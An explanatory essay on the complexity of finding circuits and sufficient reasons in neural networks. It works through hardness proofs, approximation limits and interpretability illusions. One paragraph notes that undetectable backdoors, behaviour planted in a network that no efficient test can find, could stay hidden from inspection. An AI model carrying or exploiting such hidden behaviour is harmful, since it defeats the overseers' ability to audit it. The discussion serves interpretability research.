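# The computational hardness of finding circuits in neural networks, and how it differs from cryptographic hiding

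## What is circuit discovery, and what would make it intractable?

Circuit discovery is the search inside a trained neural network for a small group of components that accounts for something the network does. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and training, rather than a human designer, sets the constants in that arithmetic (the weights). The people who trained a network can print every weight and still not know which ones matter for a particular answer. Researchers look for circuits on the guess that a small part of the network often produces a given behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) call this guess the circuit hypothesis in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

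Suppose a network trained on hospital records predicts a disease years earlier than any doctor can. A hospital could deploy it, or researchers could instead take it apart, find the sign it relies on and teach that sign to doctors. AI safety researchers call this second plan Microscope AI, or more plainly knowledge extraction, because the network is used as an instrument for studying the data and never acts in the world. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, collected versions of the same hope from across the cognitive sciences. Researchers there point out that they can read every weight and alter any neuron in an artificial network, which they cannot do in a brain. The paper called this optimism folklore and asked how much computing time the extraction would take.

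Circuit discovery could fail for two reasons. The search may take too long for any computer to finish, even when every number in the network is visible and nobody has tampered with it. Or someone may have built the network so that inspection fails, much as anyone can see an encrypted message without being able to read it. The mathematics of long searches comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Deliberate hiding falls under cryptography, which uses much of the same vocabulary but needs stronger assumptions.

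### A network small enough to search by hand

Most of the theory concerns the multi-layer perceptron, a network of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. This function is usually the ReLU, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Adolfi and colleagues define a version whose last layer instead uses a step function, which outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons, so difficulties with the simple network also arise when studying a transformer neuron by neuron.

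A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons together with the connections among them, and its size is the number of neurons in it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, two hidden neurons A and B, and one output neuron:

A = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
B = relu(x₁ − x₂)
output = step(A + B − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
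| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals x₁. One way to find out which neurons produce that behaviour is ablation, which means switching a neuron off, usually by fixing its value at zero. On the input (1, 1), ablating B doesn't change the output, so the other four neurons form a sufficient circuit for that input, meaning they reproduce the output by themselves. On (1, 0), the same four neurons give 0, while the full network gives 1. A circuit is faithful when its output matches the full network's on the inputs under consideration. A local claim of faithfulness covers one known input or a finite list of them, and a global claim covers every possible input. The four-neuron circuit is locally faithful on (1, 1) but not globally faithful.

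A smaller circuit keeps x₁, B and the output neuron and switches off x₂ and A. B then computes relu(x₁), so the output equals x₁ on all four inputs. No circuit with fewer than three neurons does this. But someone who prunes one neuron at a time can miss this circuit. If they work with the input (1, 1) and remove B first, they reach the four-neuron circuit and get stuck, because every further removal breaks the output. Removing x₂ first leads to the three-neuron circuit.

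In the small circuit, B fires on the input (1, 1) only because the ablation removed x₂. In the intact network, B is silent on that input and A alone produces the output. Researchers criticise zero-ablation because zero is a somewhat arbitrary value and a neuron may behave differently in isolation than in the running network. The alternative, activation patching, leaves the whole network on and overwrites a chosen neuron's activation with the value it had on some other input. If the network runs on (1, 1) and A is overwritten with its value from (0, 1), the output flips to 0. Doing the same to B changes nothing. Patching therefore singles out A, which the smallest sufficient circuit does not contain. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and how hard a question is to answer can depend on such details.

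### Many candidates do not make a problem hard

A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons, which at 300 neurons already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of subsets alone does not make the search intractable, because many problems with astronomically many candidates have fast solutions.

Route-finding is the standard example. If a road forks 50 times in a row, and the two streets at each fork later rejoin, a driver has 2⁵⁰ possible routes, about a million billion. But an algorithm can find the shortest route between every pair of n junctions in only about n³ steps, as Bill Gasarch notes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. With a junction halfway along each street, the map has 151 junctions, and a laptop can do 151³ steps, about 3.4 million, almost instantly. The algorithm allows junctions as stopovers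 one at a time and checks, for each pair of places, whether going through the new stopover beats the best route so far, so it never has to list all the routes. This works because any stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so the algorithm can build on the shorter routes it has already found.

There is no such guarantee for groups of neurons. In the example above, whether B could be removed depended on whether x₂ was still there. This makes a shortcut seem unlikely, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The tools for a proof come from complexity classes.

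### Solving, checking, and claims about all inputs

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k, where n is the size of the input. P is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not they can be found in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* gives the example of splitting a large number into prime factors, where multiplication checks any proposed answer. Formally, both classes consist of yes/no questions. The question "Does this network have a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on input x?" is in NP because anyone who is given such a circuit can check it by running it once on x.

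Problems in the class coNP instead have short proofs for "no" answers. Adolfi and colleagues give an example about robustness, which asks whether a network's output on x stays the same whichever neurons, up to k of them, are removed from a set H. One choice of neurons whose removal changes the output proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" has no comparably short proof in general, because it is a claim about every possible choice.

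Global claims about circuits combine both patterns. The question is whether there is a circuit C of at most u neurons such that, for all inputs x, C gives the same output as the network. Even a proposed circuit is difficult to check, because a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a single disagreement rules out the circuit. Questions of the form "there is a … such that for all …" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one above NP and coNP. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains problems harder than anything in NP.

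A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast translation into it from a problem already known to be hard. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃", is satisfied.

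3-SAT can be reduced to the question of whether a network outputs 1 on some binary input. The network has one input neuron per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one hidden neuron per clause. For the clause "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃", the hidden neuron computes relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃). This equals 1 when x₂ is true and the other two are false, which is the only case that violates the clause, and 0 otherwise. The hidden neurons for the other clauses are built the same way. The output neuron computes step(−the sum of all hidden neurons), which is 1 exactly when no clause is violated. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network of 251 neurons, which outputs 1 on some input if and only if the formula has a solution.

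So a fast method for deciding whether networks ever output 1 would also solve 3-SAT fast, and through 3-SAT every problem in NP. The argument works because the translation runs from the old hard problem to the new one. The hard networks here come from this translation, not from training. Adolfi and colleagues proved their theorems on finding small circuits by reductions of this kind, starting from problems about graphs.

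### Two ways round a hard problem

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on something small. Vertex Cover and Clique, the example pair in Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, show how this can succeed or fail. Both start from a graph, a set of n points with lines between some of them. In Vertex Cover, the task is to find k points that together touch every line. At least one end of each line must be chosen, so an algorithm can pick an untouched line, try both ends, and repeat. After at most k rounds, the search has at most 2ᵏ branches. For k = 10 that is 1,024 branches, whether the graph has a hundred points or a million, and each branch takes polynomial time. In Clique, the task is to find k points that all have lines to one another. The obvious method checks every set of k points, and for k = 10 and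 n = 1,000 there are more than 10²³ such sets.

Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that some algorithm solves it in f(k)·nᶜ steps, where f may grow very fast but c is a constant. The class of such problems is called FPT, and theorists believe Clique is outside it. W[1] is the class of problems that can be translated into Clique with the new parameter bounded by a function of the old one, and a W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique under such translations. For networks, the parameter might be the number of layers, the largest weight or the size of the circuit being sought. If circuit discovery were fixed-parameter tractable in the number of layers, shallow networks would be easy to search however wide they were. If it is W[1]-hard in that parameter, keeping networks shallow is not enough to make the search tractable.

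The other way around intractability is to accept an imperfect answer. Suppose the smallest sufficient circuit has 40 neurons. An additive approximation guarantees a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of that size, so a margin of five allows at most 45. A multiplicative approximation guarantees a circuit within a fixed proportion of it, so a margin of one half allows up to 60. Some hard problems even have an approximation scheme, which gets as close to the optimum as the user likes in return for more computing time. Adolfi and colleagues also consider three kinds of probabilistic algorithm. The first is always fast and errs on only a small number of instances, the second is always fast and gives the right answer with high probability, and the third is always right and is fast with high probability. Even if all of these were ruled out, useful methods could still exist. For the first kind,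 the number of errors may grow only polynomially with the size of the instance, while the number of instances grows exponentially, so a method can exceed the error limit and still be right on nearly all instances.

### What the hardness results assume

All such hardness results are conditional. If P = NP, every problem in NP and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy has a polynomial-time algorithm. Quanta Magazine reported on December 3, 2026 that P versus NP was still open. W[1]-hardness results need the further assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP.

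Gasarch's case for P ≠ NP rests partly on many people's failure to solve NP-complete problems quickly, and more on the fact that one fast algorithm for satisfiability would make all of NP easy. Two results from October 2026 showed that such failures alone are weak evidence for hardness assumptions. Anthropic found an algorithm that finds the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in about n^2.9995 steps when distances are whole numbers, just under the n³ that most researchers had thought unbeatable. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

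That refutation does limited damage here. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any polynomial, and that it offers nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything a computer could store. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older and weaker conjecture from 1990 remains plausible and supports slightly weaker versions of many of the same bounds. The refutation does remove one argument for the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], which the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied, though Molter still treats that assumption as the standard one in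 the field.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. But Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof supplies no technique for ordinary computation, and that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

### The worst case and the typical case

Assuming P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness theorem rules out any algorithm that is fast and correct on every instance. This is a worst-case result, so the instances that arise in practice may still be easy. Satisfiability is NP-hard, yet engineers routinely solve very large formulas with programs built on conflict-driven clause learning, a method that derives a new constraint from each dead end in its search. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm behind the October refutation will never beat clause learning.

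Adolfi and colleagues reasonably defend worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody yet knows what typical interpretability problems look like, so it makes sense to ask first what is solvable without extra assumptions. Their claim that experiments suggest the worst case captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty is harder to accept. A worst-case theorem puts no lower bound on the effort that any one trained network requires, and a search method's failure in an experiment may be due to a flaw in the method rather than a hard problem.

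Cryptographers need average-case hardness, because a code that is unbreakable in the worst case but usually easy to break is useless. Average-case hardness means that no fast algorithm can solve more than a small share of instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as the products of two large random primes. P ≠ NP is not enough to guarantee this, so cryptographers make stronger assumptions. The known constructions of undetectable backdoors (planted behaviour that no efficient test can find) also rest on such assumptions. Fortnow uses the name Optiland for a world where people get most of the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography, and he thinks AI is bringing it closer. In that world, finding circuits in a network nobody has tampered with might be manageable most of the time, while behaviour that someone had hidden with cryptography would stay hidden.

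## How hard is it to find the smallest circuit in a network?

For networks that nobody has tampered with, the most detailed results come from Adolfi and colleagues, who in 2025 proved how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient circuit in a multi-layer perceptron and analysed a range of related search problems. Their work built on two earlier papers. Ramaswamy's *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019) argued that, unless P = NP, a neuroscientist looking for the smallest set of neurons behind an animal's behaviour would need exponentially many experiments in the worst case, although P ≠ NP by itself only rules out a polynomial number. In 2024, Adolfi and colleagues showed that finding the smallest sufficient circuit in an artificial network is NP-hard, both for a single input and for all inputs at once.

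### Turning a graph into a network

The main proof is short enough to work through by hand. It starts from Clique, the search for k mutually linked points, and turns any graph into a network with four layers:

- The first layer is a single input neuron, and the input under study is 1.
- The second layer has one neuron for each point of the graph. It copies the input, so it has the value 1 whenever the input is 1.
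- The third layer has one neuron for each line. It adds the values of the two neurons at the line's ends to a bias of −1, so it computes relu(p + q − 1). The result is 1 if both ends are on and 0 if either is off.
- The last layer is a single output neuron. It adds up all the line neurons and a bias of −(k(k−1)/2 − 1), and applies the step function.

If every pair in a group of k points is joined by a line, the group has k(k−1)/2 lines. The bias is therefore set so that the output is 1 exactly when at least that many line neurons are on. This only works if the step function gives 0 for a sum of exactly zero, a convention Adolfi and colleagues adopt for the proof. Under their general definition, a sum of zero gives 1, so the output would be 1 even with one line neuron too few on.

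The question about the graph now becomes whether the network has a sufficient circuit of at most k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. That is just enough for k points, a line between every two of them, the input neuron and the output neuron.

When k = 3, the output neuron's bias is −2 and the size limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. In the first graph, points A, B and C form a triangle, and a fourth point, D, is connected only to C. The graph has four points and four lines, so the network has 10 neurons. On input 1, all four line neurons are on, the output neuron's sum is 4 − 2 = 2, and the output is 1. Switching off the neurons for D and the line from C to D lowers the sum to 3 − 2 = 1, but the output is still 1. The remaining eight neurons are a sufficient circuit within the limit, and the points and lines they represent form the triangle.

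The second graph is a square, with lines from A to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A. It also has four points and four lines, so its network also has 10 neurons and outputs 1. One line neuron can be removed, say the one for the line from D to A, because the other three still give a sum of 1. But those three lines touch all four points, so every point neuron is needed. Switching off A, for example, would also switch off the neuron for the line from A to B, making both the sum and the output 0. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has nine neurons, one more than allowed.

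Only a triangle gives a circuit within the limit. Every circuit that outputs 1 contains the input neuron and the output neuron, which leaves room for at most six others. At least three of these must be line neurons, so at most three can be point neurons, and three lines fit among three points only if they form a triangle. The same argument works for every k. A circuit within the limit exists exactly when the graph contains k points that all have lines to one another.

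For any fixed k, an algorithm can solve Clique in polynomial time by checking every group of k points. The problem becomes hard when k can grow with the graph. A graph with 1,000 points and 20,000 lines becomes a network of 21,002 neurons, and ten mutually linked points in the graph correspond to a circuit of 57 neurons. A computer can write down that network almost instantly. If it could also quickly find the smallest circuit in any network, it could quickly solve Clique, and therefore every other problem in NP.

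### Shallow networks and small circuits

The search is hard even in networks with few layers and simple weights. The network in the proof has four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and all its weights are 0 or 1. Its largest bias and the size of the circuit depend only on k. Because Clique is W[1]-hard in k, Adolfi and colleagues conclude that, unless FPT = W[1], the search is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of layers, the largest weight, the largest bias, the number of input or output neurons, or the size of the circuit, even when all of these are parameters together.

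Keeping networks shallow and their weights small may help in practice, but it does not by itself guarantee a fast search, and neither does looking only for tiny circuits.

The search is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, but this result is nearly trivial because an algorithm can just try every subset of them. Limiting both the number of layers and the width of the widest layer also makes the search tractable, but only because their product caps the total number of neurons. Researchers would like to find a quantity that stays small in large networks and still makes the search tractable, but none of those above qualifies.

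A network can also have several smallest circuits. If four points all have lines to one another, the graph contains four triangles, so for k = 3 its network of 12 neurons has four circuits of eight neurons. Someone who finds one of them may want to know how many others there are before calling it the mechanism behind the output. Adolfi and colleagues proved that counting sufficient circuits is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because anyone who has the count can see whether it is above zero.

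### One input, a test set, every input

Finding the smallest sufficient circuit for a single input is NP-complete, and checking a proposed circuit takes one run. Checking it on a test set of 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 runs, which is still polynomial. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a level above NP, when the circuit must be sufficient for all possible inputs.

The extra difficulty comes from checking whether a circuit is faithful, and leaving out a single neuron can be enough to cause it. Suppose a network with 50 binary inputs contains a neuron s that is on exactly when the inputs satisfy some logical formula, and the output neuron copies the value of s. The circuit that contains everything except s outputs 0 on every input, so it is wrong exactly on the inputs that satisfy the formula. Confirming that the circuit is globally faithful therefore amounts to proving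 that the formula has no solution, which is coNP-hard in general. Random testing doesn't help much. If exactly one of the 2⁵⁰ possible inputs is a solution, a million random tests have about a one in a billion chance of finding it.

Adolfi and colleagues use the gap between local and global problems to account for interpretability illusions, which are explanations that hold up on the data used to test them but fail elsewhere. A search method works with a finite list of inputs, so at best it solves the local problem. Solving that problem doesn't justify treating the circuit as an explanation of the network in general, though researchers are tempted to do so. Such an explanation would solve the global problem, which is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

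Such illusions do occur in trained models. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes experiments with transformers trained on controlled data, including strings of balanced brackets and a code-completion task. The experimenters simplified the models' internal representations by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely on test cases that differed systematically from the training data than on familiar data. Sometimes only the original model generalised correctly, and sometimes the simplified version generalised better, which is equally a failure of faithfulness.

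These experiments don't show that computational hardness causes the illusions. They used compression and clustering, which are standard procedures, and did not search for a smallest circuit. Agreement on a finite list of inputs doesn't imply agreement on the rest, no matter how much computing time is available. The network built from the triangle is an extreme example. On input 0, no point neuron or line neuron is on, the output neuron's sum is −2, and the output is 0. The output neuron alone also gives 0, so it is a sufficient circuit for input 0, and no nonempty circuit is smaller. On input 1, the only other input, it gives the wrong answer. Even with unlimited computing time, a search for the smallest circuit on input 0 could return this neuron.

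Requiring circuits to be faithful on every input would rule out illusions, but the theorem implies that in the worst case researchers can neither find nor check such circuits in a reasonable time. They have to rely on testing circuits on more inputs or better chosen ones. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study how networks develop during training, recommends testing an explanation on deliberately altered data, where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts no longer do. This distinguishes the mechanism from the shortcuts much better than drawing more examples from the original dataset. However, researchers still have to guess which shortcuts to break, and they can miss a rare exception like the one in the formula example.

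*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples used to find a concept's circuit with others that mean the same can produce a substantially different circuit. We would expect this if many networks contain several small circuits for the same behaviour, like the four triangles above. A noisy search method would also produce this instability, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the instability alone.

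### Other searches, and how close a fast method can get

Researchers look for other kinds of circuits besides sufficient ones. In an ablation search, they look for the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output. In a clamping search, they look for the smallest set that changes the output when its neurons are held at a chosen fixed value. In a patching search, they copy activations from a run on one input into runs on other inputs, and look for the smallest set of neurons for which this produces the first input's output. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks all of them. To test robustness, researchers check whether the output stays the same when any k neurons are removed from a chosen set.

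Adolfi and colleagues analysed all of these, with the following results:

| Search | On given inputs | On all inputs | Approximations that no fast algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | arbitrarily close to the optimum; within a fixed number of neurons |
| Smallest set to ablate | NP-complete | NP-hard | within any constant factor |
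| Smallest set to clamp | NP-complete | NP-hard | within any constant factor |
| Smallest set to patch | NP-complete | NP-hard | within any constant factor |
| Smallest necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard | within any constant factor |
| Robustness to removals | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | within a fixed number of neurons |

An entry marked "hard" rather than "complete" is only a lower bound, so the problem may be harder still. All entries in the last column depend on the usual assumptions, P ≠ NP or FPT ≠ W[1].

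The entries in the last column differ greatly in strength. For ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, the theorems rule out any fast algorithm that always comes within a constant factor of the smallest size. Suppose we want the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes an output. No fast algorithm is guaranteed to find, in every network, a set at most ten times as large as the smallest one, or even a thousand times as large. An algorithm may still do far better than that on most networks.

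For sufficient circuits, the theorems rule out much less. They exclude a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which would have to meet any margin the user chooses. So there is some margin that no fast method can always meet. The theorems do not rule out a constant-factor approximation, such as a fast method that always returns a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest one.

The reduction behind the result, which Adolfi and colleagues sketched in their 2024 paper, shows how little the result excludes. It starts from Vertex Cover instead of Clique. A graph with v points and e lines becomes a network of v + 2e + 2 neurons, and the network has a sufficient circuit of 2e + k + 2 neurons exactly when k points are enough to touch every line. For example, if a graph has 100 points and 300 lines, and 60 is the fewest points that touch every line, its network has 702 neurons and its smallest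 circuit has 662. Returning the entire network without searching would exceed that minimum by only 6 per cent. As long as every point has at least one line, the entire network is less than twice as large as the smallest circuit. The reduction can therefore show that it is hard to get within a few per cent of the minimum, but not that it is hard to get within a factor of two.

The reduction from Clique has the same limitation. For k = 10, any circuit that outputs 1 needs at least 45 line neurons and 10 point neurons, which makes at least 57 with the input and output neurons. Any 45 line neurons and the point neurons at their ends, together with the input and output neurons, form a sufficient circuit of at most 45 + 90 + 2 = 137 neurons, so we can get within two and a half times the minimum without searching.

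The 2024 paper also excludes algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit. If an algorithm never returned more than five superfluous neurons, Adolfi and colleagues would put six copies of the hard part into one larger network, connected so that the larger circuit has to contain a circuit in every copy. Five superfluous neurons can't reach all six copies, so at least one copy would contain a smallest circuit, and the algorithm would have solved Clique. The argument works for any fixed number, but a fixed number matters less as circuits grow, because five extra neurons are a much smaller share of a circuit of 10,000 than of a circuit of eight.

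If some further widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, NP-hardness also rules out the three kinds of probabilistic algorithm that Adolfi and colleagues considered, so using randomness does not generally avoid the worst-case hardness.

How much these exclusions matter depends on what the circuit is for. A researcher who plans to read a circuit neuron by neuron would much rather have 40 neurons than 4,000, but may hardly care about the difference between 40 and 45. None of the theorems on sufficient circuits rules out a fast way to find one with 80 neurons when the smallest has 40. Adolfi and colleagues show that a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient but would stop being so if at least one particular neuron were removed, is quick to find, although it may be far larger than the smallest one.

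### A hard search in a network that does almost nothing

The network in the Clique proof outputs 1 on input 1. On input 0, the point neurons are off, so the line neurons are off too, and the output is 0. The output therefore always equals the input, and anyone can learn the network's full input-output behavior by running it once on each input, even if it has 21,002 neurons.

The proof shows that selecting a small part of a network can be hard even when the network's function is obvious. Adolfi and colleagues write of the "combinatorial heart" of these problems, which in this proof is the choice of which neurons to keep. This limits circuit discovery, but it is much weaker evidence for a limit on knowledge extraction, because someone who only wants to know what the network has learned doesn't need the 57-neuron circuit.

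*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides interpretability into two phases, finding the part of the model responsible for a behaviour and then interpreting what that part does. The paper cites Adolfi and colleagues for the view that the first phase is intractable "in its naive form", and treats the second as a separate task with its own challenges. It can also be hard to determine a network's behaviour even when its circuit is fully understood. In a network built from a logical formula, a researcher might know the role of every neuron, down to the clause each one checks, and still not know whether any input makes the network output 1.

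One could object that a theorem about such artificial networks has no bearing on networks that do something useful. Ramaswamy, whose hard cases were also simple-looking circuits that map a stimulus to a response, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if even those are hard to understand, it is natural to expect circuits with more complex computations to be at least as hard. This doesn't follow in general. The networks in the Clique proof compute something simple, and all of the difficulty comes from their wiring, which copies a graph that could be anything. A network with a far more complicated function could have wiring that makes its smallest circuit easy to spot, for instance if one group of neurons produces the output and the others barely affect it. Whether training tends to produce such wiring is a question for experiments.

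The objection also has less force against the result on global sufficiency. With ten binary inputs, 1,024 runs are enough to check a circuit on every possible input, and two runs are enough for the Clique network. When so few runs are enough, the global problem drops back into NP. The networks that raise it to Σ₂ᵖ must therefore have too many possible inputs for anyone to check a candidate circuit on all of them, as practically all useful networks do.

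Adolfi and colleagues (2024) chose worst-case analysis because it is not yet known what typical interpretability problems look like. They point out that their results concern the problem itself rather than any particular method, so they apply equally to an algorithm, a human expert or a team of both. The theorems are useful mainly because they imply that a better search algorithm or a more patient researcher cannot get around the hardness without exploiting something specific about the networks at hand. Adolfi and colleagues likewise write that fast methods will have to draw on additional knowledge of the problem's structure or on restrictions to the architecture. Anyone who presents a fast and reliable method for finding smallest circuits should therefore say what property of trained networks makes it work.

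Even if a search finds the smallest circuit, researchers may be unable to tell that it is the smallest. Suppose a method returns a circuit of 57 neurons. Running the circuit confirms that it is sufficient, but doesn't confirm that no circuit of 56 exists. For the square, a short argument about every possible choice of three lines showed that eight neurons are too few. For large networks, a short proof of this kind does not always exist unless NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt.

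For many purposes, people would lose little by not knowing the smallest circuit. Doctors who want to learn from a disease-predicting network, for example, care about which signs in a patient's record it relies on, and those signs are inputs, not neurons.

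## How hard is it to say which inputs a decision depends on?

Suppose a network flags patients based on three yes/no entries in their records: fever (x₁), cough (x₂) and vaccination (x₃). It flags everyone who has both a fever and a cough, and everyone who is unvaccinated. As a formula, the rule is "(x₁ and x₂) or not-x₃". *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to illustrate how a ReLU network can carry out a logical rule.

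One patient has a fever (x₁) and a cough (x₂) and is unvaccinated (x₃). Because the patient is unvaccinated, the network would flag them whatever the other two entries were. A set S of input features is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if every input that agrees with x on S produces the same output as x, so {x₃} is a sufficient reason here. {x₁, x₂} is also a sufficient reason, and although neither of its features is sufficient alone, it is twice as large as {x₃}. As with circuits, removing one item at a time can therefore end at a set that isn't the smallest.

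### Checking a reason and finding the smallest one

A sufficient reason explains a single decision, but the output must stay the same however the remaining inputs are filled in. Checking {x₃} takes four runs, one for each combination of fever and cough. If a record has 60 entries and the proposed reason fixes ten of them, the other 50 can be filled in 2⁵⁰ ways, and the reason fails if any one of these changes the output.

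Checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a network's output is coNP-hard. In the network built from a logical formula, an input that violates the formula gives the output 0, and the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when the formula has no solution. That network has only one hidden layer, so making networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) cites Adolfi and colleagues, among others, for the result that finding a smallest sufficient reason also remains hard with a single hidden layer.

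Searching for a small set of features that determines the output adds a second quantifier, because the question becomes whether there is a set of at most k features such that, for all values of the other features, the output stays the same. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for multi-layer perceptrons. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit for one input is only NP-complete, so explaining one decision by its inputs is harder, in the worst case, than explaining it by its neurons.

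### Which models are easy to explain

Barceló and colleagues asked whether the common belief that simple models are more interpretable has a counterpart in complexity theory. They compared multi-layer perceptrons with two simpler kinds of model, perceptrons and decision diagrams. A perceptron is a single neuron that applies the step function to a weighted sum of the inputs. A decision diagram is a flowchart in which each question is about a single feature and no path tests the same feature twice. Decision trees are decision diagrams whose branches never merge.

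| Question about a decision | Perceptron | Decision diagram | Multi-layer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features flip the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many completions give output 1? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

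A smallest reason is easy to find for a perceptron because each input contributes separately to the sum. The flagging rule is a perceptron, step(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃). For the unvaccinated patient with a fever and a cough, the sum is 2. Changing the fever or cough entry would lower it by 1, and changing the vaccination entry would lower it by 2. To find a smallest reason, we sort the features by these amounts and keep the largest ones until changing the rest cannot bring the sum below zero. Keeping x₃ is enough, because changing both the fever and cough entries leaves a sum of 0, which still gives output 1.

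In a decision tree, features interact, but the tree lists all the cases. An algorithm can check a reason by going through the leaves compatible with the fixed values and testing whether they all give the same decision. A tree with 121 leaves needs at most 121 of these checks. Choosing the features is still hard because each one's usefulness depends on which others are in the set, and Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest reason is NP-complete even for trees. A general network has neither separate contributions from each feature nor a short list of cases.

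How the models rank depends on the question. Perceptrons are easier than trees when we look for a smallest reason and harder when we count completions, although the count for a perceptron is easy to approximate. All the hardness results for networks hold even for a small fixed number of layers. Parameterized complexity makes finer distinctions, and Barceló and colleagues used it to show that determining whether a few changes can flip a decision is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result assumes that the weights have few digits and that an unproved conjecture about a hierarchy of classes similar to W[1] is true.

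Someone who wants explanations could therefore choose a model whose inputs contribute separately. A neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds up the results. Bassan and colleagues (2026) generalise the sorting trick to these models. They first bound how far each small network could push the sum towards the opposite decision, using verification software that proves properties of a network over a whole region of inputs. They then sort the features by these bounds and find the cut-off by binary search. With 1,000 features, the search takes about ten further verification queries, whereas the usual method takes 1,000 and only guarantees a reason from which no feature can be dropped. The resulting reasons hold for changes within a chosen distance of the original input.

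Finding a smallest reason can still be hard for additive models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that it takes polynomial time when each input has only a few listed values, because an algorithm can try every value of each input. When inputs are continuous or have a very wide range, the problem is coNP-hard for additive models with neural components, since finding the lowest output of even one component can be hard. Additive models also can't represent every rule. For example, with yes/no inputs, none can flag exactly those patients who have one of two signs but not both.

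A combination of simple models can be hard to explain even when each model is easy to explain. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding a smallest reason for such a vote is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as it is for networks. Limiting every tree to a constant size doesn't help, but limiting the number of trees makes several explanation tasks easier, including checking a reason. For example, three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can go through one by one.

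For linear models, by contrast, two are already enough to make explanation hard. One model can test whether a weighted sum is at least t, and the other whether it is at most t. Together they test whether the sum is exactly t. Deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly t is subset sum, a classic NP-complete problem.

### Reasons that hold with high probability

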